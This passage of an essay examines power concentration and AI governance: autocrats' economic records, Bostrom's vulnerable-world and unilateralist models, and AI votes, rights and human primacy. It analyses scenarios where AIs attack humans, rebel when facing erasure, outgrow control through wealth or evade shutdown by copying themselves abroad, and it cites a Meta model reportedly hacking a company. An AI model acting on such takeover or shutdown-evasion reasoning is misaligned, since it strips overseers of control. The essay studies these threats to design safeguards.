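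Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in a minority who find the right view, act on it and bargain with everyone else. This minority could be as small as one person in a million. If only a few people hold power, probably none of them will belong to it. For example, if one person in a thousand belongs to the minority, a randomly chosen board of 12 has a 1.2% chance of including a member, while a randomly chosen group of 10,000 almost certainly includes several. Representation may still not be enough, because a majority could ban what the minority values most.

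The essay uses a calculation to test whether pessimism about other people's values is a reason to seize power. Suppose a woman has a billionth of the world's power, nobody else will ever come to share her values, and the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she ruled alone. If she makes herself a hundred times more powerful, the future's value rises to a millionth. Suppose instead that people's values would broadly converge. The future might then have an expected value of 8%, as on MacAskill's rough figures for the present world, and she could plausibly add more than a millionth by working to prevent extinction. She therefore does better to act as if convergence is possible. The argument is weakest for the people who worry everyone else, because it exempts anyone who could multiply their power enormously, as the head of a project on the verge of superintelligence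 might.

### How sole power could change the odds

Contests for sole power favour people who are willing to lie, threaten and break agreements. Suppose one candidate in ten is ruthless in this way, and a ruthless candidate is nine times as likely to win as one who isn't. Half of all winners will then be ruthless. If a randomly chosen candidate has a 10% chance of governing well, and ruthless people never do, the winner's chance is only 5.6%. These numbers are invented, but the effect should grow with the size of the prize, because someone competing for sole power has more to gain from cheating than someone competing for one seat among thousands.

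Rulers may also learn less once nobody can oppose them, because officials who fear for their jobs hold back bad news. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) describes Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. He replaced officials at will, had people jailed, often on corruption charges, and gathered a fortune of around $5 billion while the average income fell by half or more. AI advisers need not fear dismissal, so they might speak more freely than his officials could. But a ruler who controlled their training could make them as reluctant to disagree as human officials.

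Sole power could also improve the odds of a good long-run future. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that investment for the future requires people to consume less now, which causes discontent. Voters may throw out a government that asks this of them, so if a good future requires sacrifices, a secure autocrat may be better able to impose them. Economists have tested whether autocrats at least make their countries richer.

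### Evidence from the record of rulers

Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a simple comparison of growth under different leaders would confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Among 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data. They compared average growth in the years before and after each death, and asked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

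It was. Their estimates imply that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by 1.5 percentage points, enough to make a country about 35% richer after 20 years. Leaders had this effect on growth in autocracies but not in democracies, and the effect was larger where the ruler faced fewer constraints. This fits the model, in which one holder of power produces a very good or very bad result and many holders produce something in between. But the test counts changes in both directions, so it can't show whether autocrats do better or worse on average.

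Rizio and Skali studied that question using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Successful autocrats, whose countries grew unusually fast, were no more common than chance would predict, but harmful ones, whose countries grew unusually slowly, were significantly more common. Growth in the five or ten years after a successful autocrat took office was no different from growth before, so most of these rulers seem to have inherited their success. Growth fell after a harmful one took office. On this evidence, rule by one person adds more bad outcomes than good ones. But other economists cited by Rizio and Skali conclude that political leaders in general hardly affect growth, so the question isn't settled.

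Studies of countries that become democratic support the same conclusion. Democracy tends to spread through a region in waves, so a country is more likely to democratise when its neighbours do, whatever the state of its own economy. A study by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson used this pattern to help separate the effect of democracy from its causes. Rizio and Skali report that this study found that democracy adds roughly 1 to 1.7 percentage points to the yearly growth of income per person. The method has a weakness, because neighbours that democratise may also become better trading partners and raise growth that way. Elias Papaioannou and Gregorios Siourounis compared countries that democratised between 1960 and 2003 with similar countries that didn't, and put the gain at about one percentage point.

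In 2008, Acemoglu published a model of why concentrated power could do well at first and badly later. In an oligarchy, the owners of existing businesses persuade the state to keep competitors out. This does little harm while those owners are among the most capable people. Over time, skills change and new opportunities arise in industries the owners don't know, but the barriers remain, and the oligarchy falls behind a democracy that started with higher taxes.

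All of these studies measure growth, which is a poor guide to the value of the far future because nearly every moral view welcomes it. The disagreements that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe begin after people have satisfied the wants they share, and national income data don't help settle them. A ruler could double incomes and still permanently commit a society to a cruel ideology. The autocrats in these samples also needed human soldiers and workers, had rival states to fear, and eventually died (Jones and Olken's method depends on these deaths). A world ruler with automated police and no successor would not face these limits, so the historical record probably understates how much harm such a ruler could do.

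More depends on the individual ruler when fewer people can stop him. This finding is more likely to carry over, because it follows from the definition of sole power. The record also gives no reason to expect sole rulers to be better than average, so anyone who wants to concentrate power in the hope of wise rule needs other evidence that the ruler will be wise.

### Domination by a good ruler

Some people would object to a sole ruler even if he were certain to govern well. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other has no control over how he does it. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start at any time and the slave therefore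 has good reason to flatter him. On this view, the subjects of a benevolent dictator are unfree for the same reason.

This argument applies even to the head of an AI project who is sure of her own values, because it doesn't depend on whether she is right. MacAskill's definition of viatopia, which covers a society's whole history, is compatible with this objection.

Non-domination requires people to have control over those who hold power, but it doesn't require equal power. A country can have a strong president and police force without domination if its citizens can direct and dismiss them. A company can also dominate people who depend on a service it can withdraw at will. Pettit's argument doesn't settle how much danger people should accept to avoid domination. Someone who expects a world of many armed actors to end in extinction may think a dominant ruler is the lesser evil.

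### Superintelligence for everyone

In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that the remedy for concentrated power is to give everyone superintelligence. He made the case first in a Wall Street Journal article, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and then at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August. Like Moorhouse and MacAskill, he starts from the conflict between people's values. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, so each person should have an AI agent that pursues that person's own goals, and the agents would keep one another in check because their aims compete. In his example, someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

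The courtroom example works because each lawyer can answer the other and a judge decides. It is less useful where attack is easier than defence. A million people with excellent biology tutors can't offset the harm done by one person who releases a pathogen. Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power, that governments can control dangerous materials more easily than knowledge, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done much damage with them. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but that might be too late if the first example was a severe pandemic.

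Zuckerberg concedes a more basic difficulty, which is that a self-improving AI might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. A system with 1% of the world's computing power would then have slightly more effective capacity than the other 99%, and the balance of power would be gone. He suggests that several laboratories might reach this stage at about the same time, and that companies should commit most of their computing power to people's own goals, but no company can bring about either alone.

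One objection to the plan, which Shimabukuro (2026) attributes to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that Meta would distribute access to superintelligence but keep power over it, because every agent would run on Meta's infrastructure and under its licences. Goertzel compares this to owning a home in a company town. A republican theorist would also object, because a company that can switch off everyone's agent dominates its users however generous it is. Zuckerberg says he doesn't want to be the sole decision-maker and has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria, though he acknowledges that he still controls the company.

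The newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg worries about someone monopolising AI systems when people may be unable to control them. His essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). If nobody can reliably control such systems, handing out more of them doesn't give people more power. Zuckerberg replies that billions of people will adopt agents only if they trust them, so wide use would prove that the problem was solved. But wide use wouldn't prove this, because people can come to trust a system that behaves well only while it has little to gain from behaving badly.

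### When anyone could cause a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could have tried to ban glass, but many cities would probably have been destroyed before anyone brought the weapon under control. People were lucky that a real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

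Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing what almost everyone condemns, and they can't reliably solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

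He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and can't be deterred. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. He estimates that persuading half of them to change their minds would reduce the danger by perhaps 5 or 10%, because a powerful enough weapon might need only one willing user.

This danger changes the model's result. Suppose that each holder also has a 1% chance of destroying everything, and that the square-root curve applies. The expected value rises from 0.10 with one holder to 0.225 with ten, then falls to 0.11 with a hundred and practically zero with a thousand. It peaks at between 15 and 20 holders. But the calculation assumes that everyone with a share of power can also destroy the world, whereas a society could let billions of people own property and vote while very few could make a pathogen.

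Many independent actors can be dangerous even if none of them is malicious. If a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, every state has a reason to strike, even though all would be better off if none did. Such incentives can be hard to remove. The world had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, although all sides understood the risk. Private gain can have a similar effect. Bostrom thinks that a gain of less than 1% of their annual income might tempt half the world's people to do something that would devastate civilisation if half of them did it.

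His general remedy combines policing that can stop almost any individual with a global authority that can restrain states. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch the recordings for signs of danger. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system would take destructive power from individuals by giving great power to whoever ran it.

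### Acting alone and blocking others

Many independent actors can do harm even if all of them are well-meaning and equally wise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an action that any one of *N* people can take on behalf of everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates its true value *V*, makes a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F(e)* is the probability that an error is no greater than *e*, the probability that somebody acts is

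*P = 1 − F(−V)^N*

Suppose the action is harmful, with *V* = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The probability that someone goes ahead rises with the size of the group, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. It is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20, the number of countries in the paper's example of a nation that decides by itself to cool the planet. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner, who thought a few could do little harm.

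Vetoes produce the opposite error by blocking good actions. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each of whom can block a resolution. If they judged with the same errors and cared only about the common good, at least one of them would block a resolution worth +1 in 58% of cases. Giving more people a veto therefore makes both harmful and good actions less likely, while giving more people the freedom to act makes both more likely. For decisions that can't be undone, whether a society spreads vetoes or the freedom to act may matter more than how widely it spreads them.

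Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasoning, or act only when their own estimate is well above zero. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if it is at least 1. Following this advice would reduce the errors without concentrating power, provided people know that others face the same choice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that the historical record doesn't support a general rule of conformity, and says Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Dissenters who act alone have sometimes been right when everybody else was wrong. The objection is strongest for actions that others can reverse, and weaker for something like releasing a virus, where no one can undo the harm.

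### A single decision-maker at the top

Bostrom calls a world a singleton if it has one decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its authority. This decision-maker could forbid arms races, settle disputes between states and decide once whether to take an action that 20 governments could otherwise take separately. It could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a single AI, so the argument for having one final authority is separate from any argument for giving that authority to a few people. A parliament that answers to billions of voters could enforce a ban on engineered pathogens as firmly as a dictator could.

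Bostrom himself warns of the main danger, that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live, and nobody could move to a country with different rulers. When one of 200 governments makes a mistake, the other 199 can learn from it. Voters could remove a bad world government only while it still held honest elections.

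Bostrom's argument supports an authority with much narrower powers than a government that decides everything. It would have to stop the few acts that nearly everyone condemns and prevent conflicts that could devastate civilisation, but it could leave all other matters to smaller groups. He adds that one dominant superpower able to impose order in an emergency would also be enough, as far as his hypothesis is concerned. Someone who accepts Pettit's argument would reject that arrangement unless the rest of the world had some control over the superpower.

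Bostrom doubts that it would work to keep power spread and create the authority only when a specific threat appears, because a reliable surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that a society could build the system in advance and leave it largely unused. That would shorten the delay, but it would also give whoever next took over the government a ready tool of control.

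## Which beings should hold power: the tests, and the case of AIs

Even a democracy with billions of voters needs a rule about who can vote. Every democracy denies the vote to some of the beings whose lives it controls, such as children and farm animals. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, people will have to decide whether to exclude them too.

It helps to separate four things a being may have: moral status, which means its interests count; legal protection from harm; economic rights, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue; and a vote.

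| | Interests count | Legal protection | Economic rights | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign resident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely in national elections |
| Ten-year-old child | Yes | Yes | Can own property, but adults manage it | No |
| Hen | Yes, on many moral views | Some | No | No |
| Company | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Companies have economic rights although nobody thinks they feel anything, so a legislature could let AIs own property just because doing so was useful. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls this kind of status "fictional legal personhood" and contrasts it with "legal identity", a non-fictional kind of personhood. The difference would matter most if the legislature later withdrew the status, which would wrong nobody unless the AIs had interests of their own.

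### Tests for a vote

One test gives a vote to everyone whom a decision affects. If a country dams a river, farmers across the border may lose their water, so they should have a say. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who votes. If they reject the dam, the farmers lose nothing, though they could have lost a lot. He concluded that the test has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He also considered alternatives, such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

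An AI would easily pass this test if it had interests, since a law on deleting old systems could end its existence. If it had none, nothing could be good or bad for it, and it would fail. Anyone who relies on this test must therefore first settle whether AIs have moral status.

A narrower test gives a vote to everyone who has to obey the laws. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl held that a democracy must include all adults subject to its laws, except people passing through and people shown to be mentally incapable. This leaves out the farmers but includes long-term immigrants. Present AIs hardly qualify, because if a chatbot libels someone, the victim sues the company behind it. They would come closer if they could own property and be sued for their debts, so giving AIs economic rights would strengthen their claim to a vote. Companies obey laws and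 pay taxes without voting, but they have no interests apart from those of the people involved in them.

Dahl excluded children because they aren't competent to govern, and he accepted that every democracy must make some judgement about competence. Officials can abuse that judgement, as they did in the American South when they used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting. To guard against this, Dahl presumed that every adult is competent unless there is strong proof otherwise. AIs raise a different problem, because an AI may understand tax policy better than almost any voter. If competence were enough, that AI would have a stronger claim to govern than most humans. Competence works better as a minimum requirement for beings who already have some other claim to a vote.

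Democratic methods can't settle which of these tests to use, as the political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983. A vote on who may vote needs an electorate, choosing that electorate by vote would need an earlier one, and so on. This ends only when someone decides without a vote. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted for it by a similar margin. Women could not vote in either referendum.

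Humans alone will likewise make the first decision about whether to give AIs votes, but AIs that get votes could then help decide whether to admit more AIs. A society can later admit AIs that it wrongly excluded, but if it wrongly includes them, there may no longer be a human majority to reverse the decision.

### Interests that count through guardians

Beings without a vote can still have someone to speak for them, but voters or their representatives decide how much power that person has. Courts appoint guardians for children in custody disputes. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, one chosen by the Crown and one by the river's Māori tribes. The Swiss canton of Zurich had a public lawyer who represented animals in cruelty cases, but in 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to require such lawyers nationwide.

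Guardianship works fairly well for children because most parents love their children, every voter was once a child, and children grow up to vote and complain about how adults treated them. None of this is true of hens, and farmers kill tens of billions of hens and other birds each year.

AIs can argue for themselves, but their makers train them in what to say. A company that profits from an AI's work would be a poor guardian for it. An independent guardian would need at least the right to inspect how the company trains its systems and to sue the company. A legislature could go further and give guardians seats, as some people propose for guardians of future generations.

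### The evidence on the moral status of AIs

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness, and checked several AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but also no obvious technical obstacle to building a system with these properties. They assumed that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If it also requires a living body, an AI could have all 14 properties without being conscious.

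An AI's answer when asked whether it is conscious is weak evidence, because it learned to talk from the writings of conscious people and its developers then adjusted its answers. A 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic partly avoided this problem. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but this shows that some of its reports depended on what was happening inside it and didn't just imitate human writing. Still, a system could have access to its own states without feeling anything.

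Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a billion running copies of an AI have interests. The expected number of beings with interests is then ten million, but copies of one system probably all have interests or all lack them, so the actual number is probably either zero or a billion. Ignoring the interests of a billion beings could be an enormous mistake, and so could giving weight to a billion systems that have no interests. Precautions that require little sacrifice therefore make sense. In 2025, for example, Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the models it had released. Giving AIs the vote would require more sacrifice, because it would transfer power from beings who certainly have interests.

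### Votes that can be copied

Suppose that a country has 50 million human voters and gives one AI a vote. The AI then runs 51 million copies of itself, each with the same claim to a vote as the original. Together the copies hold 50.5% of the votes and can pass any law that needs a simple majority. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one AI could become more than 51 million in 26 hours. If only 60% of the humans voted, 30 million and one copies would be enough. If each copy cost a dollar to run on polling day, the majority would cost at most about $51 million.

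Whoever decides what an AI values could benefit from this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that a few people at each leading AI company are now primarily responsible for the character of its models. He described a range of possible AIs, from one that only obeys to one that has its own goals and helps only when it wants to or gets paid. If AIs that only obey could vote, their owners would in effect have more votes.

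A single model can hold a million conversations at once, and it is unclear whether to count it as one being or a million. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract between humans and AIs, leaves the question open for public discussion.

A country could allow one vote per lineage, meaning all the copies descended from the same original. Copying an AI would then add no votes, but a company could train thousands of slightly different originals, and officials would have to decide how different two systems must be to count as separate. If the copies were persons, the rule would also be unfair to those that had lived apart for years and come to disagree.

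Limits on copying AIs would preserve the principle of one being, one vote. But no liberal society limits how many children people may have in order to protect an electoral majority, and the limits would sacrifice much of what makes AI useful, since much of its usefulness comes from running many copies. Officials could instead require licenses only for copies that vote and let others work without a vote, but this would create a class of beings identical to the voters except in their rights.

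A fixed minority share of seats would stop AIs from gaining a majority, however many there were. If a billion AIs shared 10% of the votes and 50 million humans shared 90%, each human vote would weigh as much as 180 AI votes. But even a small share can be powerful. In a parliament where two human parties hold 45% each and AIs hold 10%, any two blocs can form a majority, so each bloc has a third of the voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index.

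Giving AIs no vote avoids all of this, but it leaves any AI that has interests dependent on human goodwill. For now it is the safest of the four options, because a country could still move from it to any of the others. It is much easier to defend if independent guardians can take the AIs' side.

### Minds that gain more from each resource

AIs might also have a claim to most of the world's resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described "super-beneficiaries", beings that gain far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans do. A digital mind might need very few resources to stay alive and run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting more experience into each year. Its designers could also give it stronger pleasures, no chronic pain or boredom, and wants that take few resources to satisfy. If the resources for one good human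 life could support a thousand equally good digital lives, anyone who wanted only to maximise total wellbeing would give the digital minds everything.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. This would produce almost as much total wellbeing as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be very good for humans if digital minds made the economy vastly larger. In an economy a million times the size of today's, 0.01% would be a hundred times everything the world now produces. If the economy grew only tenfold, humans would get a thousandth of today's output.

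The compromise also depends on who has the power to enforce it. Beings can have a strong claim to resources without having a claim to govern, just as a sick child may need the most expensive care in a family without deciding how the family spends its money. Humans could therefore keep control while devoting most resources to digital minds. If digital minds took control instead, they might have no reason to leave humans the 0.01%.

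In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman want developers to consider the welfare of the AIs they create, and to store old systems instead of erasing them so that a wiser society could later make amends. They also think some liberal principles would have to change, because a society can't keep both equal votes and unlimited freedom to reproduce if a mind can copy itself in minutes.

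In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that this way of thinking is dangerous because utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's review of three books, finds the same implication in more cautious writers. The arguments in all three books seem to lead to ranking humanity far lower, though the books stop short of that conclusion. A reader can accept it, or reject it as absurd and infer that one of the principles behind it is false.

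People can reasonably reject a principle because of what it implies, but they are poor judges when the implication is that they should lose their own privileges. Slave owners also found it absurd that they should give up what they had.

### Trade as an alternative to conflict

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights on different grounds. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they ask which rights would make humans safer, whether or not AIs have moral status. They imagine capable AIs whose goals conflict with ours. Humans can either leave such an AI alone or try to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI can either leave humans alone or try to disable them. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, with the humans' payoff first.

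| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 otherwise. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for humans whatever the AI does, and the same holds for the AI. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both sides attack and get 1 each, when they would get 3 each if both kept the peace.

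Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would make little difference, because humans would still be free to switch off an AI whenever they saw a need. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Suppose these rights allow a long series of trades that lasts only as long as the peace and raises the value of peace from 3 to 7 for each side. A surprise attack is worth only 5, so neither side has a reason to attack if it expects the other not to.

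That last condition matters because a side that expects an attack still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by keeping the peace, so war remains a possible outcome even with trade. Economic rights would have to be in place before the two sides began to fear each other. Small trades would help because each side could test the other without risking much.

Salib and Goldstein don't include votes in this basic set of rights, and their game suggests why. Both sides enter a contract only if they expect to gain, so each new contract gives them another reason to keep the peace. A vote, by contrast, gives its holder a share of control over everyone, including those on the losing side, and each vote given to an AI reduces humans' share. Because AIs can multiply, humans would have reason to fear losing power permanently at the next election, and so to attack before it.

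### Paying AIs and making them cautious

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In an essay for Forethought, he suggests giving AIs welfare rights and ownership of themselves, so that people would have to pay for their labour. Both measures would improve an AI's situation by its own standards and so reduce its incentive to take over. He adds that the cost would slow AI development, which he thinks would be useful in itself. But a country that paid its AIs would be at a disadvantage against countries that didn't, so the rule would probably need an international agreement, and he expects compliance to be very hard to verify.

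Payment works best on an AI that dislikes risk. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill proposed training AIs to prefer a guaranteed amount of what they want over a small chance of a lot more. Such an AI would be more likely to make a deal than to attempt a takeover, even if training accidentally gave it a bad goal.

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of seizing all resources and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it would demand a guaranteed share of at least 30% to give up the attempt. A more cautious AI, for which the value of resources grows only with the square root of its share, would find a guaranteed 9% just as good as the gamble, because √0.09 = 0.3. If its probability of success were *p*, it would accept any share above *p²*. That threshold is 0.25% for a 5% chance of success and 64% for an 80% chance.

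People can offer AIs the least in a deal while the AIs are still weak. An AI's caution does little good unless people offer it something for cooperating. An AI that expects humans to erase it has nothing to lose, so it would choose even a slim chance of successful rebellion over certain loss. The AI must also believe that humans will deliver what they offer, and a promise from a company that can retrain it at any time isn't very convincing.

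In the interview, Wiblin suggested the simpler option of building AIs that follow instructions and have no goals of their own. They would have no use for power, so nobody would need to bargain with them. MacAskill thought this was a strong argument but wasn't sure it works. AIs learn from text written by people with goals, so an AI built without goals might pick one up at random. An AI that learned to obey any order might also come to resemble people who do that, whom he described as psychopaths. He regards this as an empirical question, which researchers could test by training AIs with and without their own goals and comparing how they behave.

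### When AIs no longer need to trade

Both proposals face the objection that economic rights would let AIs outgrow human control. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while human wealth grows by 5%. After about 22 years, AIs would own half of all wealth. They could pay for lobbyists, advertising and research, so people could lose most of their real influence even if only humans could vote, as accounts of gradual disempowerment describe.

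The peace might not last either. If AIs could do everything humans do at less cost, trade with humans might be worth 1 to them instead of 4. Peace would then give them 4 and a successful attack 5. Some trade could continue because of comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by hiring one, because her time is worth more in court. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the trade will be worth much. If an AI can do an hour of human work for one cent, nobody will pay a human more than a cent for it. Assadi's argument that AIs would respect human property to protect their own doesn't depend on human labour, so it is the better defence here, despite Mowshowitz's objection.

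A legislature could tax AI wealth, cap it, or forbid AIs to own weapons, newspapers and data centres. But in the game above, a tax that took 3 of the 4 units an AI gained from trade would cut its payoff from peace to 4, making attack the better choice again. The limits have to preserve human control while still leaving AIs better off trading than attacking. This becomes harder as AIs grow stronger. If a successful attack were worth 8 to them, even untaxed trade would not be enough to deter one. Economic rights are therefore more promising for a period when humans and AIs have comparable power than as a permanent settlement.

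It is also hard to say how secure the rights should be. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* argues that a stable legal status could give advanced AIs an incentive to cooperate. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that people don't yet understand AI rights well enough to settle them, and recommends laws that expire unless a legislature renews them. These aims conflict, because an AI that may lose its property in 20 years has less reason to cooperate as that date approaches. One compromise would be to let the general rules expire but guarantee whatever AIs had already earned under them.

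*Against Coercion* goes much further. It would give each AI legal ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and of the computing power it needs to exist. It compares these rights to a person's right to bodily integrity and would make them just as inalienable. It acknowledges that a superintelligence might accept the contract only because doing so was safer at first, and replies that such an AI would have rational reasons to stay loyal. But computing power is also what an AI would use to outgrow everyone else, so an unlimited right to it would give away the strongest means of control.

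*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AIs rights need not make it illegal to switch them off, though many people fear it would. Courts already balance human rights against one another when they conflict, and switching off an AI, unlike killing a person, needn't harm it permanently. A law could therefore let officials suspend a dangerous AI at once but require a court hearing before anyone erased it. This answers the legal objection, but a legal right to switch off an AI is useful only while humans are still able to do it, and a rich AI could keep copies of itself in countries that don't cooperate.

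### The case for human primacy

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, published on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball argued in a personal capacity that humans should remain in charge. He imagines a company whose AIs do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any human rivals, even those who use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop steering it. If this happens throughout the economy, the market may come to serve machines as much as people.

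This is a form of gradual disempowerment, and Ball argues that people shouldn't mistake it for progress. Competition rewards companies for beating their rivals, whether or not they serve anyone's considered interests, human or artificial. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that many people in the AI industry already accept the end of human primacy because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

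Ball argues against inevitability by pointing out that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. This shows that they were wrong about the pace, so legislatures have more time than those people expected, but it doesn't show that the process will stop. Ball conceded that if autonomous companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

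Ball also made a moral argument, according to a hostile review in The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. He argued that humans are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it, and that AIs may join the conversation but must recognise that it is a human one. He called this attitude "human chauvinism". The reviewer objects that it values human activity merely for being human and doesn't explain what makes human life valuable.

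The historical argument has another weakness. Landowners could once have claimed that they had built the state and labourers were only joining in, although labourers had done most of the building. If AIs did most of the world's work for two centuries, the same argument would begin to favour them.

Three considerations make a stronger case for human primacy than history or the idea that humans matter more. Humans certainly have interests, while nobody knows whether AIs do. Humans who keep power can share it later, but they may be unable to recover it once they give it away. Most people also think that a nation of 50 million may decline to give 51 million newcomers the vote on the day they arrive, even if the newcomers are their equals in every way. These considerations support human control for now, but they don't justify cruelty to AIs or their permanent exclusion, and the case weakens as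 the evidence about AI minds improves.

Human primacy is also compatible with very few humans having any power. According to the Harvard Salient's review, Ball would limit AI through agreements and incentives because he fears that direct regulation would drive dangerous development underground. The review objects that this could leave a few companies with a monopoly. A legislature that wants most people to keep their influence has to restrain both AIs and their owners.

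### What the law says now

No country gives AIs a vote, and courts have so far refused to treat them as persons even for narrow purposes. American federal appeals courts ruled in 2022 that an AI can't be an inventor under patent law, and in 2025 that it can't be the author of a copyrighted work. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", but the idea never became law.

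Some American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of nature. In January 2026 the Oklahoma legislator Cody Maynard proposed a similar ban, saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that he mainly wanted to stop companies from blaming their AIs for car crashes or for harm to children who talk to chatbots. Most of Oklahoma's attempts to regulate AI stalled that session, according to Eger's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order* (2026).

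Maynard's worry about blame is reasonable, but states can address it without banning AI personhood. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work, even though employees are persons, and a legislature could make AI companies liable in the same way. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Heather Alexander argues that states should keep their options open instead of rejecting the possibility of AI consciousness now. A state could repeal a mistaken ban more easily than it could undo a premature grant of votes, but until it did, any AI that had interests would have no legal standing to defend them.

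Bans on legal personhood for AIs may also do little to prevent AIs from holding economic power. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under existing American law, someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow an AI's decisions, and then withdraw. If he is right, the company could own property, sign contracts and sue at the AI's direction, even in a state with such a ban.

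## Whether and how future generations can hold power

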